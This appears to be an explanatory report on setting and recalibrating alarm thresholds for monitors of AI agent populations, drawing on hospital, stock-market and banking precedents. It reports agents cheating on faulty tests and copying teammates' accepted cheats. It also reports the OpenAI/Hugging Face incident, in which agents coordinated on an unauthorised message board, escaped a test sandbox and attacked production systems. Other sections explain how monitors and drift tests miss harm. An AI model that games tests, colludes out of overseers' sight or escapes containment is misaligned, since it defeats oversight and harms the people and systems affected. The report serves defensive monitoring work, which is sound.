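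In the first experiment, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also varied the record while keeping everything else the same. Without an accepted cheat in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With one, the shares were 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

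The largest experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planting to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it remains unclear how often such outbreaks start in practice.

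Giving the company's agents a shared notebook would be a universe change of this kind. The model, its instructions and the monitor's threshold would stay the same, but the base rate of misconduct could rise many times over. Testing each agent alone before the change would not reveal this risk.

When a behavior spreads from agent to agent, a proportional threshold also triggers later in a larger population. If one agent starts to cheat and the number of cheaters triples each round, a 2% threshold triggers in the third round in a population of 500, with 27 cheaters, and in the seventh round in a population of 50,000, with 2,187 cheaters.

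Copying also makes an average miss rate misleading. A monitor that misses 20% of harmful runs would miss about 20 of 100 unrelated cases, but if all 100 use the same trick and the monitor can't recognise it, it could miss every one. For the same reason, testing detection on 59 copies of one trick is closer to testing one case than 59.

Flagging one agent's cheating doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked better, but it was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. A monitor that queues alarms for review the next morning may therefore be too slow, even if its threshold is right.

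### Thresholds calibrated on people

Many companies monitor their computer networks with thresholds that they or their suppliers set before agents arrived. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces the term **embedded population assumption** for the combination of agents and environment that a safeguard was calibrated for. The paper argues that current safeguards assume human users, and that deploying agents "categorically violates" this assumption. A safeguard that worked for people may then fail even though it hasn't changed.

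The best figures on this come from Intezer, a company that sells automated triage of security alerts. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' security teams and found that 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of these (about 69,000) as noise, meaning legitimate activity that had set off a detection rule written before agents existed. Another 5.8% (about 4,200) were real risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off, and 0.02% (about 15) were attacks.

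The rules fail because coding agents open command shells, download packages and read stored credentials as part of ordinary work, and a human account that did the same might well belong to an intruder. One rule reported a possible remote-control connection when an agent was only looking for a free port on its own machine. A single rule at a single customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, after an agent used a standard Windows program to set up its working environment.

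Because the agents use their owner's account, the monitor pools their behaviour with the owner's. This is another case of a pooled threshold, with people as the original group. Fishbein suggests adjusting the noisiest rules and running agents in an isolated environment, partly to make their activity easier to tell from the user's. Ignoring alerts from agents would be a mistake because it would also discard the 4,200 real risks.

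AI-related alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein doesn't report how many agents the customers had, so the growth could come entirely from more agents at the same false positive rate. The 94.1% noise share also doesn't show that the rules treat agents worse than people, because most alarms are false whenever real attacks are rare. The individual rules are stronger evidence, since several of them flagged ordinary agent behaviour as an attack. Intezer also classified the alerts itself and sells a product that filters them. None of the attacks it confirmed came from a customer's own agents, and most were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies.

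CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, reports that agents now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does. Elsewhere it makes a different claim, that leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads from people. According to both versions, agents are adding to the work of telling expected activity from malicious activity.

"Categorically" seems too strong a word to cover every kind of safeguard. A rule about which records an account may open doesn't depend on how people usually behave, and agentnorm's check of this kind raised no false alarms on an unfamiliar agent. The argument applies best to thresholds for speed, volume and unusual commands, where human habits determined what counted as normal.

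Many companies have not yet worked out what should replace those habits. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals in a November survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Pogorelec adds that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at doing so. About half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents were rating their own employers, and nobody checked whether the organisations rated effective had better thresholds than the others.

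### A precedent from hospitals

Hospitals have measured what a sudden change in a monitored population does to a fixed threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. This is how the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case compared with the week three weeks after it:

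| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but their absence can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced at most the original 953 alerts a day, equal to 14% of patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before. Two weeks later, alerts had risen to 1,504 a day.

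The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues didn't evaluate the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a hospital, and the usual response to these alerts was meant for bacterial sepsis, so it may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. If the company moves simple enquiries to a cheaper chatbot outside the monitor and keeps the agents for disputes, the monitor could raise more alarms over fewer runs, even if no agent changes. If the company had expected alarms to fall in proportion to runs, it would then have too few reviewers. It should track the share of runs with an alarm separately for each kind of work, and know in advance who can pause an alarm that has become unmanageable.

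The hospital evidence is harder to apply to the size and speed of changes in agent populations. A company can add 49,000 agents overnight, or change every agent that runs on a model by updating it, while a hospital's patients can't change that much at once. Agents may also try to stay below the threshold, which patients don't do. Most hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, so they can count the cases that the score missed, but a company may never discover that an agent leaked a customer's address. When Michigan paused its alerts, nurses were still at the bedside, but if a company pauses the monitor of 50,000 agents, there may be nobody else watching them.

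## Deciding when to recalibrate and doing it

When a threshold no longer suits the agents, the company needs to recalibrate, which means computing a new threshold from new reference data and approving it. Waiting too long leaves the monitor running with unknown error rates, while careless recalibration can raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses behaviour somebody should have stopped.

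### Events, drift tests and the calendar

The most direct trigger for recalibration is an event, such as a new model version, a new tool, a new kind of agent or a new way for agents to communicate. The company usually knows about these events in advance, so it can restrict the agents before the threshold fails. When Vaid gave agents a shared record of past work, cheating spread even though their model and instructions stayed the same. Only an event trigger would have prompted a check before any agent cheated.

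Event triggers miss unannounced changes. A supplier may update a hosted model without notice, customers may bring different problems, and agents that learn from each other may change gradually. Events can also outpace recalibration, for example if the model changes every week and recalibration takes three weeks. The company could instead run a short check after each small change, comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks, and recalibrate fully only if their scores differ.

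A statistical test for drift can catch unannounced changes by comparing recent scores with reference scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tried one on four classifiers that judge whether a prompt is harmful. The test measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a frozen set of earlier ones. This distance is the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of the two sets at or below that score. Because the earlier set is frozen, it doesn't absorb slow change the way a moving baseline does.

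Each of Leong's 800 simulated streams switched from harmless prompts to another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The test eventually raised an alarm on every stream, but Leong counted only 86.8% as valid detections. For the rest, the test had raised an alarm before the switch or on a matching stream that never switched. With a window of 100 scores, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average. Nearly all the prompts after the simulated switch were harmful, so most real changes would take longer to detect.

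A drift test's threshold also needs calibration. When Leong used harmless traffic from several sources, including code and creative writing, the test's false alarm rate was 23.4% instead of 4.3%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule. A quarterly review will eventually catch slow changes that no event marked and no test detected, but a threshold that fails the day after a review can stay wrong for three months. Recalibrating when nothing has changed can also do harm, because each new sample shifts the threshold by chance and may let misbehaviour into the reference data. The scheduled task should therefore be to check the threshold and replace it only if the check fails. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts verification without modification as a valid outcome.

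A company needs all three triggers. Events should prompt recalibration whenever possible, drift tests should catch unannounced changes, and a regular schedule should cover the rest.

### Why a drift test cannot identify harm

Suppose the customer-service company finds that the number of runs scoring above its threshold of 70 has doubled, from 579 a day to 1,158. Acceptable runs may now score higher, raising false alarms from 499 to 1,078 while the number of harmful runs stays at 100. Or acceptable runs may score as before, and about 830 runs a day may be harmful. Because the scores come from a mixture of acceptable and harmful runs in unknown proportions, their overall distribution could be exactly the same in both cases. If so, no test on unlabelled scores could distinguish the two cases, however much data the company had.

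Reading 50 of the alarms would show whether acceptable runs had shifted or harm had increased. Three or four would be real if acceptable runs had shifted, and about 29 if harm had increased. When a drift test detects a change, people should therefore investigate and label some runs before changing the threshold.

The opposite error is harder to detect. If the 100 harmful runs began to score like ordinary ones, the distribution of the day's 50,000 scores would move by at most 0.2 percentage points at any score. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing two full days would need a gap of about 0.9 points to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the monitor could start missing every harmful run without triggering the drift test. In one of Leong's tests, text that attackers had added to harmful prompts made a classifier score them as safe. The drift test on that classifier's scores missed these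 prompts in 38 of 40 trials, although the trials reused only 22 prompts.

### Circuit breakers in the US stock market

US stock exchanges have a long record of recalibrating an alarm. After share prices fell by almost 23% in one day in October 1987, the exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers. From 1988, a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two more. At the time, these were falls of 12% and 19%, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government group that recommended the limits expected quarterly reviews to keep the percentages about the same.

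The limits stayed at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996, they equaled falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The SEC urged the exchanges to raise them, and the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that a 4.1% fall would by then have halted trading. Neither limit had ever stopped trading, so there were no false alarms to show how far the threshold had drifted.

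In early 1997 the exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, which was still too low. On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell by 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Soon after trading resumed, it reached the 550-point limit, which closed the market 30 minutes early. The SEC staff found that trading had been orderly and that neither stop had been necessary. Prices had fallen about three times as fast after the first halt as in the hour and a half before it, possibly because investors hurried to sell before the next one. The badly set halt may have worsened the fall it was meant to contain, though the staff could not establish this from a single day.

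In April 1998 the exchanges moved to limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The New York Stock Exchange would convert these into points every quarter, using the Dow's average closing value in the previous month (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). These limits turned out to be high. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices plunged and regained most of the loss 20 minutes later without triggering a halt (Courthouse News). Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* describes the next revision, which set the limits at 7%, 13% and 20% of a broader index, the S&P 500, and required daily recalculation. The new limits took effect in 2013 and halted trading four times in March 2020. After the exchanges studied those halts, the SEC made the rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

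Recalculating a limit only keeps it at the same percentage. It could not have shown that 10% was too high, and changing that figure took a separate decision. Daily recalculation also lets slow changes add up. If the market fell 6% on each of five days, it would lose 27% without a halt.

The comparison with agents is imperfect. A 10% fall in share prices means much the same loss to investors in any year, but a threshold set so that 0.1% of agents' runs exceed it does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. If the agents get worse, recalculating the threshold will raise the score that a run needs to trigger an alarm.

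### The procedure in order

Suppose the company uses a threshold of 85, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%, and wants to move its agents to a new model version. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the change.** Liu and colleagues list the identifiers of the model and its provider, the settings for sampling and routing, the versions of the harness and tools, and the data the agents use. The company should add the version of the monitor and the old threshold. It should also write down now what the new threshold must achieve, before anyone has seen results.
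2. **Apply interim protection.** The company moves 20 of its 1,000 agents first and keeps the old threshold in force. It stops these agents from issuing refunds above $50 and has people read a larger random sample of their runs, because nobody yet knows the threshold's error rates for the new version.
3. **Collect new reference data** from those 20 agents, covering weekends and the end-of-month billing rush if possible.
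4. **Review the data for misbehaviour.** Reviewers read the highest-scoring runs and a random sample of the others, then remove the harmful ones.
5. **Compute the threshold** from the remaining runs, and check its false positive rate on runs kept aside for the purpose.
6. **Test for misses** with past incidents and planted cases.
7. **Run the old and new thresholds side by side** on live work.
8. **Approve or reject the new threshold** against the requirements from the first step.
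9. **Keep the old threshold for rollback**, together with the model version, monitor and reference data that it belongs to. The old threshold suits the old agents, so restoring it while leaving the new model in place would not restore the old error rates.

The company can then move the remaining agents and lift the temporary restrictions in stages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and permanently requiring approval for some actions.

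### How long it takes

The 20 agents complete 1,000 runs a day. A threshold with only one reference run above it would be very imprecise, so the company wants at least 10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that takes 10,000 clean runs, or 10 days. The actual false positive rate will then be between about 0.05% and 0.16% for nine out of ten reference sets. Waiting for 100 runs above the threshold would narrow the range to about 0.08% to 0.12%, but would take 100 days.

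Moving all 1,000 agents at once would produce 10,000 runs in less than five hours, but those runs would all come from one part of one day, and the whole population would be working under an unchecked threshold. A group of five agents with a combined 50 runs a day would take 200 days to produce that many, so it needs either a less demanding target or the same pooled data and narrow permissions as a new kind of agent.

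The review adds several days. At the old base rate of 0.2%, the 10,000 runs would include about 20 harmful ones. By reading the 200 highest-scoring runs, reviewers should be able to remove most of the harmful runs that would push the threshold up. A random sample of 500 runs is meant to reveal common misbehaviour that the score misses. It would contain about one harmful run at the old base rate, but about 15 if the new version misbehaved in 3% of its runs.

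The random sample is far too small to measure the miss rate. In Jarmak's example, 100 ordinary items include two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The company therefore also needs planted cases and past incidents.

Replaying a past incident tests only whether the monitor still detects the old version's misbehaviour. The company should therefore also have the new version act out the same kinds of misbehaviour in a test environment, although instructed misbehaviour is often more obvious than the real kind. A planted case that fails to run because of a technical fault should not count as a success. Liu and colleagues record such cases separately from passes and failures.

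### Running two thresholds side by side

Suppose 0.5% of the new version's acceptable runs score above the old threshold of 85, and recalibration gives a new threshold of 90. During a trial, the monitor compares every score with both thresholds, and reviewers see all alarms from the old one. If the company approves the change, only runs that score between 85 and 90 will stop raising alarms. With 20 agents, there are about four such runs a day, so reviewers can read every one.

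If they read 40 in ten days and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that no more than 7% of such runs are harmful. The full population would produce about 200 such runs a day, so the change could still silence alarms on as many as 14 harmful runs a day. A short trial can reveal an obvious mistake, but it can't replace the planted cases. If the new threshold were lower than the old one, the company would instead need to read the additional alarms and check that they fit within its alert budget.

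Comparing two model versions on the same tasks is harder, because an agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a median of 13% of task results changed between pass and fail when researchers reran an unchanged agent, and the same percentage changed when they replaced the harness. The company should therefore run the old version twice and look for differences between versions that are larger than the differences between those two runs.

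The old arrangement should stay in place if the new one fails its requirements. In another experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers edited the harness around a model and always adopted the version that did best on a visible set of tasks. Accuracy on other tasks fell from 65.8% to 56.1%. When they weighed each edit's gains against its new failures before adopting it, accuracy was 66.5%. A company that tries many thresholds and picks the one with the best test results similarly risks worse results in use.

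### What recalibration restored in tests on tool calls

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, measured how a threshold fails as scores drift and how much recalibration helps. They studied attacks in which hidden text changes one field of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Their monitor scores how strongly untrusted text has influenced each field and allows the field if the score is low enough. Fields with different roles, such as payment accounts and email bodies, have separate thresholds. For the riskiest roles, they capped the share of fields that could be both corrupted and allowed at 2%, which limits missed attacks but not false alarms.

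They measured drift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If scores fall into a few categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. For example, if the shares of low, medium and high scores change from 90%, 9% and 1% to 80%, 15% and 5%, the differences are 10, 6 and 4 percentage points, so the distance is half of 20 points, or 0.10.

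Rahman and colleagues used recorded traces from four models and added increasing noise to the scores in nine stages. The frozen threshold for payment accounts, recipients and similar fields exceeded its 2% budget once the scores' distance from the original distribution reached about 0.41. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that is a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations. With recalibration at each stage, the rate of missed attacks stayed near 0.3%.

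The 0.41 figure is a poor general rule for when to recalibrate. The correlation between distance and missed attacks was only 0.10, and the frozen threshold's average at every stage was between 0.5% and 1.0%, well within the budget. A single frozen threshold for all roles did much worse, rising from 1.7% to 5.7%. Attackers had also targeted 85% to 94% of the fields in question. In the customer-service company, where 0.2% of runs are harmful, the monitor could start missing every harmful run without the total variation distance exceeding 0.002.

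Rahman and colleagues also show that, with a frozen threshold, the rate of missed attacks is at most the original budget plus the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.41, the bound is 43%, which is true but of little practical use. Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new conditions removes the distance term from the bound.

Recalibration cannot make a bad score useful. When attackers avoided copying their text word for word, a frozen threshold missed 4.8% of corrupted fields on average and up to 60% in the worst case. Recalibration cut the average to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields, because harmless and corrupted fields had nearly the same scores. Recalibration can also make a threshold less strict. On eight transfers to new models or attacks, frozen thresholds set separately for each role let no corrupted fields through, but after recalibration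 the worst miss rate averaged 0.8%, probably because the method chooses the most permissive threshold that fits the budget.

### Thresholds that recalibrate themselves

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold after every observation instead of waiting for a formal recalibration. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for predictions that come with a range, where an error is an outcome outside the range. In a monitor of agents, an error would be an alarm on an acceptable run. The monitor keeps a working rate αₜ, sets its threshold at the score that this share of the reference scores exceed, and updates the rate after each run:

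αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A false alarm lowers the working rate, which raises the threshold. Each run without a false alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

For any sequence of T observations, the average error rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting rate and γ is the step size. With a target and starting rate of 1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 199/T. After 10,000 runs, the average could still be anywhere from 0% to about 3%. Guaranteeing an average within 0.1 percentage points of the target would take 199,000 runs, which is four days of runs for the whole company and more than six months for the 20 trial agents.

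The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the monitor can still perform poorly over shorter periods. With the same settings, three false alarms in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the monitor would then raise no alarms for the next 97 runs, however high they scored. A smaller step would avoid this, but the monitor would adapt more slowly. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method to adjust to changes in how fast the data shift, with fewer assumptions.

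Both versions require the true outcome after each step. Gibbs and Candès tested theirs on the volatility of share prices, which anyone can calculate once the day's prices are known. The customer-service company learns whether a run was acceptable only if somebody reads it. It could control false alarms by promptly labelling every alarm, since nearly all runs without an alarm are acceptable. If it skipped the labels and counted every alarm as an error, it would be using Alqithami's rule, which raises the threshold when misbehaviour increases. To control misses, it would need labels for runs that raised no alarm, and it has almost none. The method could therefore hold the false alarm rate at 1% while the detection rate fell sharply.

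Leong tried to recalibrate without new labels. After a drift alarm, the system gave more weight to the old labelled examples that most resembled the new traffic, then recomputed its threshold. The classifier outputs a set of plausible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both), and the aim was for this set to include the correct label in 90% of cases. With the DeBERTa classifier, the method raised that share from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased requests and from 82.5% to 98.5% on known jailbreaks. The gain was only 2 percentage points on prompts containing text that attackers had optimised to fool the classifier.

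For the other three classifiers, the adaptation failed without any error message. The system estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old examples from new ones, using hundreds or thousands of numbers from inside the classifier. With so many numbers and only a few hundred examples, that model could separate the two groups perfectly. The system therefore treated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. Equal weights leave the threshold almost unchanged.

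Reducing the inputs to 32 numbers fixed this for two classifiers on known jailbreaks, raising the share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's adaptation collapsed again with 64 numbers, and adaptation collapsed for both classifiers with 128. It is hard to attribute the gains to adaptation alone, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. The failure still shows that an automatic recalibration can finish normally and change almost nothing. A company can check whether the weights differ and, more reliably, test the resulting threshold on labelled cases.

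### When recalibration makes misbehaviour normal

Recalibration is dangerous mainly because it judges the retrained agents against their own behaviour. Suppose that in 5% of its runs, the new version tells customers a refund has gone through before the payment system has confirmed it. These runs score around 88, so they raise many alarms at the old threshold of 85. The company mistakes these for false alarms caused by the new version's style and recalibrates so that only 0.1% of runs exceed the threshold. The new threshold then has to be above nearly all of these scores, at 93 for example.

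The new threshold would then pass every statistical check. The held-out runs come from the same version, so 0.1% of them would exceed it, as intended. The number of alarms would return to its usual level, and the reviewers' queue would look normal. But the monitor would no longer report the false promises or any other harmful runs that score between 85 and 93, such as leaks of customer data.

A reviewer who reads 500 random runs should see about 25 false promises, but may assume they are company policy because they are so common. Liu and colleagues' procedure offers some protection against this because it records a change in requirements separately from an improvement in the agent. If the company decides that agents may promise refunds early, someone has to change that rule openly, not as a side effect of computing a quantile.

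A second safeguard is to set absolute limits that recalibration cannot change. The company could compare agents' messages with the payment log and raise an alarm whenever more than 10 customers a day receive a false confirmation. It could also raise an alarm each time an agent opens a record that the customer's case does not require. As with a fixed limit on the error rate, retraining cannot make a violation look normal, but these limits only cover harms that the company can define and measure.

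Testing a new threshold on planted cases can protect against harms that are harder to count. Suppose the company keeps 50 recorded runs with false promises and leaks, and the old threshold caught 40 of them. If the new threshold of 93 catches only five, the company should reject it, however well it controls false alarms. There may be no threshold that catches enough of these runs and also controls false alarms, in which case the company has to correct the agents, improve the score or keep the agents' permissions narrow.

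The required detection rate on planted cases should stay the same across recalibrations. If each new threshold only had to come within two percentage points of the last one's detection rate, ten recalibrations could reduce detection from 80% to 60% without breaking the rule. The set of cases also has to grow, because new versions may misbehave in ways that the old cases don't resemble, or may recognise familiar cases as tests. The company should add each real incident to the set, and remove a case only when somebody has decided that the behaviour in it is now acceptable.

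## How fixed thresholds become governance gaps

A company can count on recalibration only if someone has a duty to do it. When the customer-service company approved its threshold of 70, it accepted that the monitor would miss about 20 of the 100 harmful runs its agents then produced each day. Suppose that over the next year the company quadruples its runs, a notebook the agents share doubles the base rate, and a new model version raises the miss rate to 34%. The company would still be using its approved threshold of 70, but the monitor would miss 272 harmful runs a day, a number nobody had decided to accept.

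Three teams could have made these changes, each for good reasons and with its own sign-off, without anyone changing the threshold. The company would then be running at a different level of risk from the one approved, and no rule requires anyone to compare the two.

### Stale thresholds, missing coverage and unanswered alarms

A threshold is stale if the monitor still scores harmful runs but too few of the scores exceed the threshold. Coverage is missing if the monitor never scores the runs at all, for instance because a team started its agents outside the monitored system. An alarm goes unanswered if the monitor works and somebody sees the alarm, but nobody stops the agents. Each gap needs a different check and a different repair:

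| Gap | How to find it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale threshold | Have the current agents act out known kinds of misbehaviour, and count the alarms | Recalibrate, or improve the score |
| Missing coverage | Compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones | Connect the missing agents, or score the missing behaviour |
| Unanswered alarm | Measure how long alarms wait and what people did about them | Add reviewers, and decide who must act and when |

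If the monitor covers a share c of harmful runs, detects a share d of those, and people act on a share r of the resulting alarms, the company responds to a share cdr of all harmful runs. With c = 60%, d = 80% and r = 90%, the company responds to 43%. Recalibration that raised detection to 90% would increase this to only 49%, while covering every agent would increase it to 72%. Before changing the threshold, the company should find out whether its gap is in coverage, detection or response.

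### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Judging by OpenAI's technical report, oversight failed mainly because of missing coverage and poor escalation rather than a badly set threshold.

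The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

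OpenAI's staff and security tools had noticed signs of trouble well before then:

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no pause |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
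| 5 July | An alarm followed the crash of an internal server, and responders found that agents had compromised it | They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity | They began stopping the tests the same day |

A lower threshold would not have helped on 27 June, because the alarm had already sounded and the responders had traced it to the right test. They let the run continue, and the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders didn't stop the run. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's report contains none of the employees' reasoning. The responders may have judged the risk badly or had no rule for such a case. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which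 teams must respond and who can stop a run.

One team's knowledge also failed to reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. They didn't understand the significance of the message board, so they dealt with the server and left the agents' behaviour alone. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, and OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier one existed. A company that used runs from such a period as reference data would have treated the unauthorised communication as normal.

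OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and they covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, including the traffic that produced six or seven moderate alerts a day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they did not run on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. A low number of alerts from the coding agents therefore gave no information about those evaluations.

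OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitoring for these behaviours while investigating the incident, so if the current system includes those improvements, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, and the review by METR and Redwood Research did not examine safeguards. An earlier page would also have achieved little if the responders had treated it like the alarm of 27 June.

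After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. In an invented example, serious messages might rise from 5 to 50 a day while the total number of unauthorised messages stays at 1,000. An alarm on the total would not go off despite the tenfold increase in serious messages, which is another reason to score them separately.

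The base rate also depended heavily on the setting. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers get. A threshold chosen for the base rate in the product could therefore be badly wrong for the same model in research. The agents' tasks mattered too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

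A threshold may still have contributed. OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. OpenAI doesn't publish its security tool's scores or thresholds, so it is unclear whether the tool gave the activity low scores or never scored it.

### A rule to pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed what happens after a severe alarm. On 27 June, work continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI's reasoning monitors are now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages people at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

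This makes the choice of threshold more important, because a false alarm can now interrupt an experiment. Suppose the monitor sends 20 severe pages a week, 19 of them false, and responders can clear 90% of the false ones in time. The rule would cause about two needless pauses a week. If a lower threshold produced 190 false pages a week, the rule would cause 19 needless pauses at the same clearance rate, and tired responders would be under pressure to declare alarms false without checking them properly. The rule also relies on people to carry out the pause, though OpenAI says it is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

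OpenAI now bases monitoring coverage on what a model can do. It requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Because coverage is tied to capability, a model change can trigger a new monitoring duty without someone having to notice later that the old arrangement has lapsed.

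### Monitoring rules that stood still at TD Bank

TD Bank had all three kinds of gap for years. Banks must look for signs of money laundering. They do this partly with automated rules that raise an alert when, for example, transfers into an account exceed a set amount. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over its failures and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement republished by the IRS, describes the bank's monitoring as "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022.

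The largest gap was in coverage. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, so no threshold could have flagged those transactions. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

The bank also applied old thresholds to a new kind of payment. In 2017 it introduced Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, reports that the bank later monitored these payments with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert if an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. But Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer sending the maximum would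 use up the whole 30-day limit just to reach the alert level. The bank handled about 300 million Zelle payments up to 2023, averaging roughly $250 each. It expected fewer than ten alerts a month from the rules it told a regulator it used to monitor Zelle. In the terms used for agents, the bank kept an old threshold after a universe change.

The bank was also slow to review many of the alerts it did generate. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000, and reviewers dealt with fewer than 60% on time. The bank responded partly by looking for ways to make investigations less rigorous.

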